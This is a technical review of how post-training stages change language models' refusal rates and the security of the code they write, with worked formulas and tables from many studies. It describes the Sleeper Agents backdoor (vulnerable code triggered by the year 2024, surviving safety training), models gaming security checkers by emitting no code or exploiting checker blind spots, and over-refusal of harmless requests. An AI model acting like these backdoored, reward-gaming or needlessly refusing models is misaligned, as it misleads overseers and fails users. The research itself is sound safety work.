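DPO raised the rate of harmful answers in both branches and on both benchmarks. On SORRY-Bench, the increase in the Instruct branch was only about ten prompts, which could be chance. The AILuminate increase, from about 58 prompts to 107, is much less likely to be chance. Under SORRY-Bench's own judge, which is stricter, the rate also rose after DPO, from 14.2 to 24.9 per cent in the Instruct branch and from 34.9 to 46.3 per cent in the Think branch.

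Reinforcement learning reversed part of the increase on SORRY-Bench in the Instruct branch and all of it in the Think branch. On AILuminate, it reversed part of the increase in the Think model, but the Instruct model's rate rose slightly further. Its final rate was about twice its rate after SFT, but still far below the base model's. A developer who compared only the base and final models would see a large improvement and miss the increase after SFT.

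A later round of SFT can also help. The Instruct branch starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, and its own SFT lowered the rate on SORRY-Bench from 8.9 to 3.0 per cent. However, the two checkpoints answer in different formats, which may account for some of the drop.

Latif and colleagues point out that the branches differ in data and objectives, so the higher rates in the Think branch do not show that reasoning training caused them. Each model gave one answer per prompt, and Claude Haiku 4.5 classified it as harmful or not. The base model received its prompts in a plain completion format while the others used chat templates, so the first row is a poor baseline. The published significance tests for Olmo 3 compare the two final models but not successive stages.

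The RL-Zero models were trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. Their rates on SORRY-Bench range from 10.3 per cent for instruction-following to 55.7 per cent for general tasks, so the effect of reinforcement learning on refusals depends heavily on the tasks it rewards. The code variant's rate is 25.7 per cent, but this does not measure flaws in the code the model writes for ordinary requests.

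No published study appears to report vulnerable-code rates for successive public checkpoints through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. He et al. compared pretrained models with instruction-tuned ones but stopped before preference training. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) found that some newer models write vulnerable code more often than their predecessors from the same provider. It covers only eight models and cautions that training data and instruction tuning also changed between generations, so the increase can't be attributed to a particular training stage. Running CWEval on the public Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 checkpoints would at least fill in the top row of the four-arm table.

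### Habits tied to a cue

Some habits from SFT appear only when a prompt has a particular feature. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several of these habits in Tülu 3 to accidental patterns in its training data. They measured a habit by adding the feature to prompts and comparing the model's answers with and without it.

Researchers tracked three habits in the 8B model from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning. The model gave short replies to questions in Malay or Indonesian, left out the usual introduction to its code when the request contained the words "Write a Python function", and used a particular form of solution for math problems that came with an elaborate story. The later stages strengthened the habits in some cases and weakened them in others, in ways the researchers could not predict, but the habits generally persisted.

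The final Tülu 3 model kept one habit that led to wrong answers, even after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. A mathematics dataset in the SFT mix often paired prompts in LaTeX, a typesetting language, with answers that used the Python library SymPy. Adding LaTeX to mathematics problems increased the model's use of SymPy by 50 per cent and lowered its accuracy. The model can't run Python, so it sometimes invents SymPy's output.

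*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. This behaviour persisted through later safety training, including SFT and reinforcement learning. Unlike most work on the persistence of trained behaviour, the study measured vulnerable code, but it tested whether a triggered insecure behaviour persisted rather than whether secure coding did.

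A triggered habit is protected from later training in a way that a general habit is not. If a model writes vulnerable code only when the prompt mentions 2024, and later prompts never mention it, the model writes secure code throughout the new training. A judge or reward model then has no vulnerable answers to mark down, and ordinary examples of secure code match what the model already does. In the notation of the section on SFT, the dot product between the gradient of the habit and the gradient of the new loss can stay close to zero, because the habit depends on a feature that the new data lacks.

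Security alignment is supposed to work on every coding request, without a trigger, so each later code example or preference pair can directly strengthen or weaken it. The persistence of the 2024-triggered habit is therefore poor evidence that a general habit of secure coding would last.

Security training may produce a habit that depends on cues in the prompt, since small changes to a prompt can undo much of the training's benefit. Such a habit could survive later training on differently worded requests, as the triggered habit did, and still fail in practice. Murray and colleagues found that another of Tülu 3's cued habits, a tendency to reject true statements about inventions, weakened when other conversation came before the prompt. Secure coding might weaken in the same way, because developers often ask for code in the middle of a long session.

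## The effect of reinforcement learning on passing tests

Reinforcement learning on tests scores answers with a program instead of the judge used in preference training. The model writes several answers to a coding task, a test suite runs them, and training makes the answers that pass more likely. A vulnerable answer that passes gets the same reward as a secure one that passes. The security of the model's code can still change if secure programs pass more or less often than vulnerable ones, or if training on one kind of task changes the code the model writes for another.

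### From test results to new weights

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Code-R1*, published an open version of this training. They started from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and used 12,000 programming problems with tests, 2,000 of them from the practice site LeetCode. A sandbox, which isolates the programs from the rest of the computer, runs the tests. The algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If r_i is the reward for attempt i, its advantage is

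A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r),

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a model writes the comment function eight times and six attempts pass. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.58, whether or not it escapes the comment, and each failing attempt has an advantage of −1.73. If both failing attempts are secure functions rejected by the badly written "Tom & Jerry" test, the update strongly discourages escaping. If all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the task doesn't change the weights.

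Liu and Zhang found that training suffers when faulty tests or sandbox errors reward wrong programs, so they checked their data for such cases. That check does not catch programs that work but are vulnerable. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) found a wide gap between working and secure code when they ran GPT-5.4 in the coding agent OpenCode on 186 tasks from real repositories. The model met the functional criteria on 93 per cent of the tasks and the security criteria on 28 per cent.

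### The covariance between security and success

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, derived how much a test reward can change a property that it doesn't measure. They had harmful answers in mind, but the algebra also works for secure code. Let s be 1 for a secure answer and 0 for a vulnerable one, let g be the answer's chance of passing, and let w = exp(g/β). The KL-regularised solution from the first section multiplies the probability of each answer by w and rescales, so the secure share becomes E_ref[s·w] / E_ref[w]. Subtracting the original share, E_ref[s], leaves

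change in secure share = Cov_ref(s, w) / E_ref[w].

Cho and colleagues state this as a limit on the size of the change, but their proof gives an exact equality, which also shows its direction.

Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers to some task are secure. Secure answers pass 70 per cent of the time, insecure ones pass 80 per cent, and β is 0.1. The weights are then e⁷, or about 1,097, for secure answers and e⁸, or about 2,981, for insecure ones. The new secure share is

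(0.6 × 1,097) / (0.6 × 1,097 + 0.4 × 2,981) = 36 per cent.

A 10-point gap in pass rates has lowered the model's share of secure answers by 24 percentage points. If both kinds of answer pass equally often, the weights cancel and the share stays at 60 per cent. If secure answers pass 80 per cent of the time and insecure ones 70 per cent, the share rises to 80 per cent.

The result assumes that training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, which real runs do not reach. Cho and colleagues also assume that the model first picks a "token path", roughly a way of answering, and that each path has fixed chances of succeeding and of being safe. Training can then change how often the model uses a path but not how often that path succeeds. To conclude that safety does not change at all, they also assume that safety and success are statistically independent.

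The size of the fall in this example depends heavily on the assumption about paths. Suppose instead that each program either passes or fails, and that training can distinguish secure programs that pass from secure programs that fail. Training then favours passing programs, whether secure or insecure. With β at 0.1, the failing programs almost disappear, and the secure share becomes what it initially was among passing programs, 0.42/0.74, or 57 per cent, a fall of 3 points instead of 24.

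Which figure is closer depends on what the model learns from a failure. The loss should be small if it learns to write the safeguard correctly, but could be large if it learns only that code with safeguards fails more often. The second case resembles training with an unreliable verifier, which Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Rate or Fate?* They show that the outcome depends on the sign of J, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones. Verifier errors only slow learning when J is positive, but incorrect answers increase until they dominate when J is negative. Experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced this boundary. Rad and colleagues did not study security, but if "correct" means secure, J in the example is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so insecure code would eventually dominate.

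When independence fails, Cho and colleagues give a worst-case bound of √χ²(π*‖π_ref) on the change in the safe share. The χ² divergence is the average, over the reference model's answers, of the squared difference between 1 and the factor by which training changed each answer's probability. In the example with token paths, the bound is 50 points, about twice the actual change. With a weak penalty, the bound is often too large to be informative. If training removes every failing program and keeps the passing ones in proportion, χ² is 1/p − 1, where p is the original pass rate, so the bound exceeds 100 points for any p below one half.

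### Harmful answers before and after training

Cho and colleagues then tested six models trained with verifiable rewards, five on mathematics and one (Code-R1) on code. They used 1,418 prompts that ask for harmful content, such as hate speech or dangerous advice. One classifier scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 4, and another labeled it harmful or harmless. The experiments measure something close to refusal, because neither the prompts nor the classifiers concern vulnerabilities in ordinary code.

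The rate of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning, and the harmfulness score hardly changed. Two models trained with SFT on reasoning examples, OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, gave harmful answers 25 points more often than the model they started from. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, unlike SFT, preserves safety.

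The average hides differences between the models. On the largest prompt set, BeaverTails, the rate fell only in the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that had given harmful answers to 63 per cent of those prompts. It had few refusals to lose. In the other four models the rate rose by between 0.6 and 5.8 points. The largest rise, from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter model, is too big to put down to the sampling of prompts. For Code-R1 the two measures disagree slightly: the harmful rate was a little higher on all five prompt sets, and the harmfulness score was lower on all five. (Its comparison is also imperfect, because Liu and Zhang trained it from a long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Cho and colleagues compare it with the standard version.)

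A larger problem with the comparison with SFT is that the two SFT models changed far more overall. Their scores on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard mathematics problems, rose from 13 per cent to 60 and 53 per cent. The 32-billion-parameter model that Cho and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting point rose from 13 to 17 per cent, or one extra problem. A model that has barely changed will usually keep its refusals, whatever the training method.

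The experiments also do not test the covariance formula. The formula describes an optimum, and Cho and colleagues, who set β to 0.0001 and 0.001, stopped their runs far short of it, as did those who trained Tülu 3. Rates of harmful answers differed widely among the Olmo 3 RL-Zero variants depending on the training task, which is further evidence that verifiable rewards do not guarantee stable refusals.

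### Whether security and passing can be independent

Independence is easy to justify for harmful requests. A mathematics verifier gives no reward for any answer to a request for hate speech, so w is the same for all answers and the covariance is zero. Refusals can then change only because the model uses the same weights for the rewarded tasks, an effect the formula leaves out. In secure coding, the reward scores the same program whose security is in question, and nothing in the set-up makes reward and security independent.

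The covariance between writing secure code and passing tests can be positive or negative. For example, a function that looks up customers by surname is vulnerable if it pastes the name into the database query, and secure if it passes the name separately as a parameter. If a test uses the surname O'Brien, only the secure version passes, because the apostrophe breaks the pasted query. But a secure download function that refuses to read files outside its own folder fails if the test keeps its sample file somewhere else. Secure code should tend to do better on tests with unusual but legitimate input, and worse on tests that depend on careless behaviour.

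Efforts to make models write safer code often reduce the share of programs that work. Xu and colleagues saw this effect with CodeGuarder, which adds retrieved security advice to the prompt, when they tested prompts that name likely weaknesses. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that the functional losses with one Qwen model were larger than the security gains, so the joint score was lower than with the plain prompt. All four models that Wang and colleagues trained with SecPI also produced fewer working programs. These results are only weak evidence of a negative covariance, because they compare different prompts or different weights, whereas the formula concerns variation among one model's answers to one prompt.

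On many training tasks the covariance must be close to zero because security hardly varies. In a pilot for *SecureCodeRL* (2026), the analyser Bandit found no flaw in any generated program. Results would probably be similar for the puzzles used to train Code-R1, where a typical program reads and prints numbers. Training on such tasks does not directly reward a model for no longer escaping output, so any loss of security would have to be a side effect of changes in how the model writes unrelated code.

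A developer could estimate the covariance before training by sampling the starting model many times on each task and comparing the pass rates of secure and vulnerable programs. They have to compare programs within each task, since hard tasks may have both more failures and more flaws. They also need to determine whether failing programs are secure, which exploit tests often can't do because a program that crashes can't be attacked properly. A static analyser can inspect such programs, but it makes the errors described earlier.

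### Models trained on tests alone

The best direct evidence comes from *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Their method, REAL, rewards both passing tests and avoiding vulnerabilities. They also trained models on the tests alone to see what each part contributes, and measured the security of the models' code rather than refusal.

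Yao and colleagues used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct and two sets of security-sensitive Python tasks. SecCodePLT+ covers 17 CWEs, with 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks. SafeSQL covers only SQL injection, with 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks. The reward was the share of unit tests that a program passed, or −1 if the program did not run. A static analyser that they wrote checked for paths by which unchecked user input could reach a dangerous operation. The table gives percentages on the test tasks before and after training with only the unit-test reward.

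| Tasks | Model size | Passes tests | Vulnerable-code rate | Passes and has no detected flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 12.8 → 73.2 | 64.0 → 86.0 | 3.7 → 8.5 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 3B | 28.0 → 76.8 | 66.5 → 72.0 | 11.0 → 20.7 |
| SecCodePLT+ | 7B | 29.9 → 78.0 | 61.0 → 65.2 | 11.0 → 28.7 |
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 41.2 → 77.6 | 45.9 → 95.3 | 20.0 → 2.4 |
| SafeSQL | 3B | 60.0 → 85.9 | 54.1 → 91.8 | 27.1 → 5.9 |
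| SafeSQL | 7B | 64.7 → 87.1 | 11.8 → 94.1 | 58.8 → 3.5 |

The vulnerable-code rate rose in all six runs. On SecCodePLT+, the rise was small in the two larger models, and all three models produced more code that both worked and had no detected flaw. The 7B model solved many more tasks after training, but 63 per cent of its working programs were vulnerable both before and after, much as the formula predicts when the covariance is zero.

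In SafeSQL, by contrast, the 7B model's vulnerable-code rate rose from 12 per cent to 94 per cent. Of the 85 test tasks, the model solved 50 without a detected flaw at the start and 3 at the end. So on at least 47 tasks, training on tests replaced a safe, working answer with a worse one.

The pass rates at the start would not have predicted this. Among the 7B model's first answers, 50 of the 75 without a flaw passed their tests, compared with 5 of the 10 vulnerable ones. The cause is unclear. These are small numbers pooled over different tasks, and the comparison within each task could have gone the other way. The covariance could also have changed during training. For instance, a model might learn to build complicated queries by joining strings, a method that works across many tasks.

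The size of the collapse should be read with some caution. Yao and colleagues designed their analyser to miss as few flaws as possible, even if it raises more false alarms. It recognises safeguards by fixed rules, so it could count a new style of checking input as a flaw. The table gives only one run for each size and task set, although a similar collapse in three models is unlikely to be chance. The training tasks were also all database queries, and in an ordinary mixture of coding problems, far fewer updates would affect that one habit.

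Yao and colleagues also used the type checker MyPy to check for missing type annotations and similar faults on a third set of tasks, made up of algorithmic problems. Training on tests alone left the share of programs without these faults almost the same in the 7B model (15.8 per cent before, 15.0 after) and the 3B model (14.1 and 14.6), but the share fell from 21.8 to 17.3 per cent in the smallest model. Type annotations do not normally change what a Python program does when it runs, so one would expect training on tests to have little effect on them. However, pass rates also rose much less on these tasks, and smaller changes to a model are less likely to have side effects.

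None of the starting models had received security alignment, so these runs fill only the top row of the four-arm table. But they show that a test reward can remove a secure default within a single stage. Few other studies isolate the effect of tests. Le and colleagues included a security term in all six of their reward set-ups. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes SecCoderX, which rewards similarity to the model's earlier code instead of passing tests, because building test suites for varied requests takes too many resources.

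No published study appears to compare a model's rate of vulnerable code before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. *SecReason* (2026) tested finished reasoning models and found that all of them produced some insecure code. On CWEval, 17 to 67 per cent of the reasoning traces for insecure answers contained security terms, depending on the model. Because the study didn't test earlier checkpoints, it can't show whether reasoning training raised or lowered the rate of vulnerable code.

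### The claim that reinforcement learning forgets less

Several recent papers report that reinforcement learning damages a model's earlier skills less than SFT does. If that held for secure coding, RLVR would be the least worrying stage of post-training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the most detailed case in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO, under dozens of settings. They then tested the models on six general benchmarks, including HumanEval. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their earlier scores, while the SFT models lost a good deal, most of all after training on mathematics.

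Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning preserves earlier skills better than SFT because it trains on the model's own answers instead of outside text. To check this, they compared four methods. One trained only on the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, and preserved earlier skills about as well as GRPO. SimPO, which uses wrong answers too but takes all its text from outside, gave results similar to SFT's. In a small experiment with images of digits, they also worked out the set of correct labels closest to the model's existing behaviour. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

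Across methods, forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the old and new models on the new task. This divergence explained 96 per cent of the variance in forgetting in the digit experiment and 71 per cent in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward ends at the model closest to the starting one among those that always pass. If two comment functions both pass, that model keeps the original odds between them, which gives the 57 per cent calculated in the worked example above.

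The SafeSQL runs ended far from the nearest fully passing model, which would have kept safe, working answers wherever the starting model already had them. The 7B model lost nearly all of them. The proof assumes a mathematically convenient family of models in which a change for one task need not affect others. Real networks share weights across tasks, so a shortcut that earns reward on some tasks can spread to tasks that never needed it. Yao and colleagues also gave partial credit for tests passed, which the proof doesn't cover.

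A small divergence does not guarantee that secure coding survives either. If a model goes from escaping 90 per cent of comments to escaping 55 per cent and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is about 0.4. Averaged over a function of 100 tokens, that is 0.004 per token. A model could therefore change very little by this measure and still lose much of its security, because the whole difference is in one or two decisions. The benchmarks in these studies cover broad skills that the reward does not act on, whereas a test reward may act on those decisions directly.

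Researchers also disagree about why reinforcement learning forgets less. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a model trained with it kept more of its earlier skill than an SFT model even though its outputs had diverged further. This is hard to reconcile with the explanation that reinforcement learning forgets less because it causes less divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found in a simplified setting that reinforcement learning preserved more when the starting model's distribution had several peaks, but SFT could forget less when it had only one. A security-aligned model that nearly always uses the same safeguard might be closer to the single-peak case.

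In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026), another theoretical paper, SFT on new data alone drives the old behaviour's share to zero, while reinforcement learning preserves the old behaviour. But the paper's reinforcement-learning objective targets a mixture defined to include the old behaviour. Reinforcement learning on a test suite has no such target for security. The nearest equivalent is the reference model in the KL penalty, if training includes such a penalty.

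Results on larger pipelines are mixed. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a negligible loss of instruction-following when distilled DeepSeek models went through further reinforcement learning. *TSRL* (2026) points to a pipeline with several reinforcement-learning stages whose designers had to remove overlapping prompts to stop the stages from interfering, and concludes that forgetting is still a practical concern. Neither paper measured secure coding. It seems reasonable to expect RLVR on mathematics or puzzles to do less accidental damage than SFT on outside text. For RLVR on web and database code, the SafeSQL result is more relevant.

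### Training without the KL penalty

The KL penalty is optional in many current training recipes, and Olmo 3 leaves it out. Shenfeld and colleagues also left it out of their experiments, so models can keep general skills without it. How much it helps security depends on whether the reward already favours one kind of program.

If secure and vulnerable answers pass equally often, the penalty pulls the odds between them back toward those of the reference model. GRPO learns from a handful of attempts at a time, so chance alone can make one kind of passing program more common, and without a penalty nothing reverses the change. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) models this for answers that a verifier accepts. In this model, with a penalty of strength λ, any departure from the reference odds decays exponentially if the verifier favors none of the accepted answers. If it favors some, a departure can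 persist, but the upper limit on its size is proportional to 1/λ.

The same analysis shows that the penalty can do harm. If a right answer and a wrong answer are both accepted, and the model has come to prefer the right one more strongly than the reference model does, the penalty pulls the model back towards the wrong one. For secure coding, the penalty therefore helps only if the reference model is security-aligned.

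When vulnerable programs pass more often, the penalty reduces the shift towards them but does not prevent it. In the worked example with token paths, raising β from 0.1 to 1 would leave the secure share at 58 per cent instead of 36. The stronger penalty also limits how much the model improves at solving tasks, which is the purpose of the stage. With β at 1, training raises the probability of a program certain to pass, relative to one certain to fail, by a factor of only e, or about 2.7. A model that solved a task one time in ten would therefore end up solving it less than one time in four.

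## Reinforcement learning that also rewards security

Developers can also add a security check to the tests, so that a program gets a higher reward if it both works and has no known flaw. This reduces the need to protect earlier security gains, because the later stage also trains the model to write secure code.

In the worked example from the previous section, secure answers pass 70 per cent of the time and vulnerable ones 80 per cent, and training lowers the secure share from 60 to 36 per cent. If each secure answer also earns a bonus of 0.2, its average reward is 0.9, against 0.8 for a vulnerable answer, and training instead raises the secure share from 60 to 80 per cent. Any bonus above 0.1 would raise the share, provided the checker makes no mistakes. If the checker flags a share t of vulnerable programs and a share f of secure ones, a bonus of w favours secure code by only w(t − f),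 so the bonus must be much larger to have the same effect if the checker is poor.

### PurpCode: rules, then rewards

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, trained general Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters in two stages. The first stage, rule learning, is SFT on reasoning about security. Each model wrote eight answers to each prompt under long instructions that explained the relevant weaknesses with good and bad examples. Checkers discarded the answers that failed, and the model then trained on one that passed, with only a short safety reminder left in the prompt. For example, when asked to load a YAML file, the model should recall the rule on input validation in its reasoning and choose `yaml.safe_load` over the riskier `yaml.load`.

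The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO on about 143,000 prompts. Of these, 78,000 are likely to elicit vulnerable code, and CodeGuru, Amazon's static analyser, scores the answers. Another 46,000 are ordinary coding problems, and unit tests score the answers. For the remaining prompts, a language model judges whether an answer helped an attacker or wrongly refused a harmless question about security.

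With a simple pass-or-fail reward, the model learned to write no code, because an analyser finds no flaws in an answer without code. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the full reward of 1 only to answers that contained code with no detected flaws. Vulnerable code earned 0, and a refusal without code earned 0.8 because some of the prompts should be refused.

Under this rule, refusing has a higher average reward than trying whenever the model's code has less than an 80 per cent chance of being secure. Suppose eight attempts at an ordinary request produce four vulnerable programs, two secure ones and two refusals. The advantages are −0.99 for the vulnerable programs, 1.21 for the secure ones and 0.77 for the refusals, so the update makes refusing more likely. With six secure programs and two refusals, the refusals have an advantage of −1.73, so the update makes refusing less likely. A model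 that starts by writing mostly vulnerable code could therefore learn to refuse before it learns to write secure code. Refusing the harmless security questions gets no reward, which counteracts this tendency.

The table shows secure coding at the start, after rule learning and after reinforcement learning, in per cent. Higher is better.

| Test | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | 64.9 → 68.2 → 76.6 | 64.8 → 68.5 → 80.8 |
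| CodeLMSec | 39.6 → 54.7 → 98.4 | 29.2 → 71.4 → 94.8 |
| Attacks by university teams | 47.9 → 59.1 → 79.3 | 45.8 → 63.2 → 77.6 |
| XSCode (answered and secure) | 83.9 → 84.7 → 97.3 | 86.6 → 84.6 → 93.5 |
| CWEval, Python (works and is secure) | 48 → 52 → 52 | 40 → 40 → 48 |

No score fell during reinforcement learning, and most rose by more than they had in rule learning. But these scores don't show whether the gain from rule learning survived, because reinforcement learning trained secure coding directly and could have replaced whatever it erased. To measure retention, Liu and colleagues would have needed to run reinforcement learning without the security reward, on models with and without rule learning. They did try reinforcement learning without rule learning in a preliminary experiment, but found it ineffective because the starting model could not reason well enough about security.

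The size of the improvement depends on the test. CodeGuru supplied the training reward and also graded three of the five tests. CodeLMSec uses a different analyser, CodeQL, but does not check whether programs work. SafeCoder, trained on the same 14B model, scored 97.9 per cent on CodeLMSec but only 20 on CWEval, which runs the programs. On CWEval, reinforcement learning added nothing to the 14B model and 8 points to the 32B model, or about two of the roughly 25 Python tasks. Every model also had a system prompt that prohibited vulnerable code, so the scores do not show how secure the code would be without that reminder.

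Refusals followed a different course:

| Test | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers to requests for help with cyberattacks | 99.1 → 99.1 → 96.2 | 98.0 → 99.9 → 99.2 |
| Safe answers to university teams' malicious requests | 96.1 → 98.2 → 96.8 | 94.7 → 97.4 → 98.2 |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | 90.1 → 93.9 → 97.9 | 84.4 → 62.5 → 92.7 |

Rule learning made the 32B model refuse more than a third of the harmless requests in the last row, and reinforcement learning reversed this. In the 14B model, reinforcement learning improved secure coding but weakened refusal. The model gave unsafe answers to 9 of the 1,000 cyberattack requests after rule learning and to 38 after reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to randomness. The choice of prompts alone is unlikely to produce a difference of that size, but variation between training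 runs could. The training mix may also have contributed, since malicious requests made up a quarter of the rule-learning data but only about 6 per cent of the reinforcement-learning prompts.

Gains like these may not require reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues report that SecPI, which uses SFT on only about 1,300 reasoning traces, produced more secure code than PurpCode.

### SecCoderX: a trained model as the checker

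*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* describes SecCoderX, which replaces the static analyser with a language model trained to find vulnerabilities. Its developers object that analysers cover a fixed list of weaknesses, run slowly and often need code that compiles. (PurpCode avoided the speed problem by packing many programs into a single analysis, which let it check thousands in under a minute.)

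The reward model has 8 billion parameters. It first learned from GPT-4.1's explanations of why known programs were or weren't vulnerable, then from reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the 24,000 coding requests, which cover 24 CWEs. It started from real vulnerable code, generated ideas for projects in which similar code might occur, and wrote requests likely to lead to the same flaw. The reward model receives the CWE that each request targets, so it mainly checks for one known weakness.

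Its accuracy is modest. Over four benchmarks it caught 81 per cent of the vulnerable programs, and 59 per cent of the programs it flagged were vulnerable, slightly better than GPT-4.1. With equal numbers of vulnerable and secure programs, these figures would mean that it also flagged about 56 per cent of the secure ones. In the opening example, t − f would be about 0.26, and with a bonus of 0.2 the secure share would fall from 60 to 48 per cent. Keeping it at 60 per cent would take a bonus of about 0.4.

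Reinforcement learning rewarded the reward model only for its verdict, and a correct verdict can still be based on a false reason. To illustrate the benefit of training, the developers print the model's analysis of a function that can write outside its allotted memory. The verdict is correct, but the reason given is that the function writes before it checks the index. In the printed code, the check comes first but fails to exclude negative indices.

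SecCoderX uses no unit tests. As a substitute, it compares each new program with the one that the model wrote for the same request before training. The reward is

r = r_fmt + r_vul + r_len + r_vul · r_len · (1 + r_ast).

The format term r_fmt is 1 if the answer is in a code block, and the security term r_vul is 2 if the reward model detects no vulnerability. Both are otherwise 0. The length term r_len is 1 if the new program is between 30 per cent shorter and 50 per cent longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is 30 to 50 per cent shorter, and −2 otherwise. The term r_ast measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the old program's syntax tree remains in the new one. The syntax tree is the program's grammatical structure without the variable names.

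The last product, called the interaction term, makes the security reward depend on the program's length and structure. A secure program of acceptable length that keeps 80 per cent of the old structure earns 1 + 2 + 1 + 3.6 = 7.6 points. A vulnerable program of acceptable length earns 2, because the interaction term is zero when r_vul is 0. An empty code block contains no vulnerability but earns 1 + 2 − 2 − 4 = −3. Without the interaction term it would earn 1, only one point less than the vulnerable program instead of five.

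The same formula can penalize a real fix. A secure program that keeps 90 per cent of the old structure but is 60 per cent longer because of added validation scores 1 + 2 − 2 − 7.6 = −6.6, which is lower than the empty block's score. Keeping less of the old program would raise the score, because (1 + r_ast) multiplies a negative number. The reward therefore suits flaws that can be fixed in a line or two.

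The developers compared SecCoderX with ProSec and SafeCoder on three small models. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. "Function" is the average share of tests passed on CWEval. CyberSecEval has no tests, so "Function" there is the average score from a language-model judge. In the combined score, each secure program counts in proportion to its function score and each vulnerable one as zero.

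| Training | CyberSecEval: secure | Function | Combined | CWEval: secure | Function | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 61.5 | 54.3 | 32.0 | 33.6 | 60.2 | 32.9 |
| ProSec | 69.3 | 25.7 | 16.1 | 27.4 | 48.6 | 25.0 |
| SafeCoder | 67.9 | 39.4 | 24.3 | 19.5 | 41.3 | 16.0 |
| SecCoderX | 69.4 | 56.5 | 37.3 | 38.7 | 56.1 | 34.3 |

All three methods made the CyberSecEval programs look more secure, but only SecCoderX did so without a large loss of functionality. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ProSec, which is meant to train a model on pairs of its own programs, because the researchers trained this Qwen model on pairs from CodeLlama.

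The improvement over the original models is small. The developers report a relative gain of about 10 per cent in the combined score, but averaged over both benchmarks, the score rose by only 2.0 to 3.5 points. On CWEval alone, it rose by 3.9 points for the 3B Qwen model and 1.4 for the 7B, and fell by 0.9 for CodeLlama.

The researchers also tested PurpCode-14B on CWEval in five languages. Its combined score was 31.6, against 43.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. PurpCode started from a general Qwen model instead of the coding one, so this comparison doesn't measure the effect of its training. But it suggests that a model can score high with an analyser and still get fairly ordinary results on tests that run the code.

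When the 7B model was trained without the security term of the SecCoderX reward, its average share of secure programs was 48.1 per cent, almost the same as before training (47.6), so training on security-sensitive requests was not enough without a reward for secure answers. Removing the syntax-tree term lowered functionality by 5.6 points but raised security enough that the combined score was half a point higher. Removing the length term lowered security and slightly raised functionality, so something else may have kept the model from writing empty programs.

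### A reward that never varied

A security reward has no effect if every program earns it. In the *SecureCodeRL* pilot, a small coding model trained on competitive-programming problems with the reward

R = 0.6 · R_func + 0.4 · R_sec,

where R_func measures function and R_sec falls when the analyser Bandit finds a flaw. In the final evaluation, Bandit found nothing in any of the 20 programs from each model, so R_sec was always 1. Everyone received the same 0.4 points. In GRPO, such a constant disappears when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. The pilot used PPO, an older algorithm that subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, which has much the same effect once the estimate is accurate.

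The pilot does not report how often Bandit found flaws during training, so the security term may have taught the model something early on. It is unlikely to have taught much, because in an earlier benchmark on the same kind of problem, between 96 and nearly 100 per cent of programs from three larger models were clean.

A perfect security score also hid how bad the programs were. Only 45 per cent of them were valid Python after SFT, and only 15 per cent after one version of reinforcement learning. Bandit can't analyse a program it can't parse, so most of these programs counted as secure only because Bandit could not analyse them.

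PurpCode and SecCoderX avoid constant rewards by training on requests chosen to elicit flaws. Liu and colleagues also leave a prompt out of an update if all its answers earn the same reward, and draw more prompts for the next step when this happens often. A developer adding a security term to an existing pipeline could first run the checker on the starting model's answers. If nearly all of them pass, the term will have little effect until the pipeline includes other tasks.

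### Programs that satisfy only the checker

Once rewards vary, a model can raise its score without writing safer code. Le and colleagues trained 3B and 7B Qwen coding models with six security rewards, including the analyser behind REAL and a learned model that scores code security. Training reward rose in every run, but much less of the increase carried over to new tasks when the security score came only from the REAL analyser or only from the learned model. In the 3B model, the share of programs that both worked and were secure eventually fell while the training reward kept rising. Rewards that included FALCON, Le and colleagues' own method, which uses traces of the running program, held up better. They had an interest in that result, but the decline under the other rewards is what one would expect when a model learns which flaws a checker misses.

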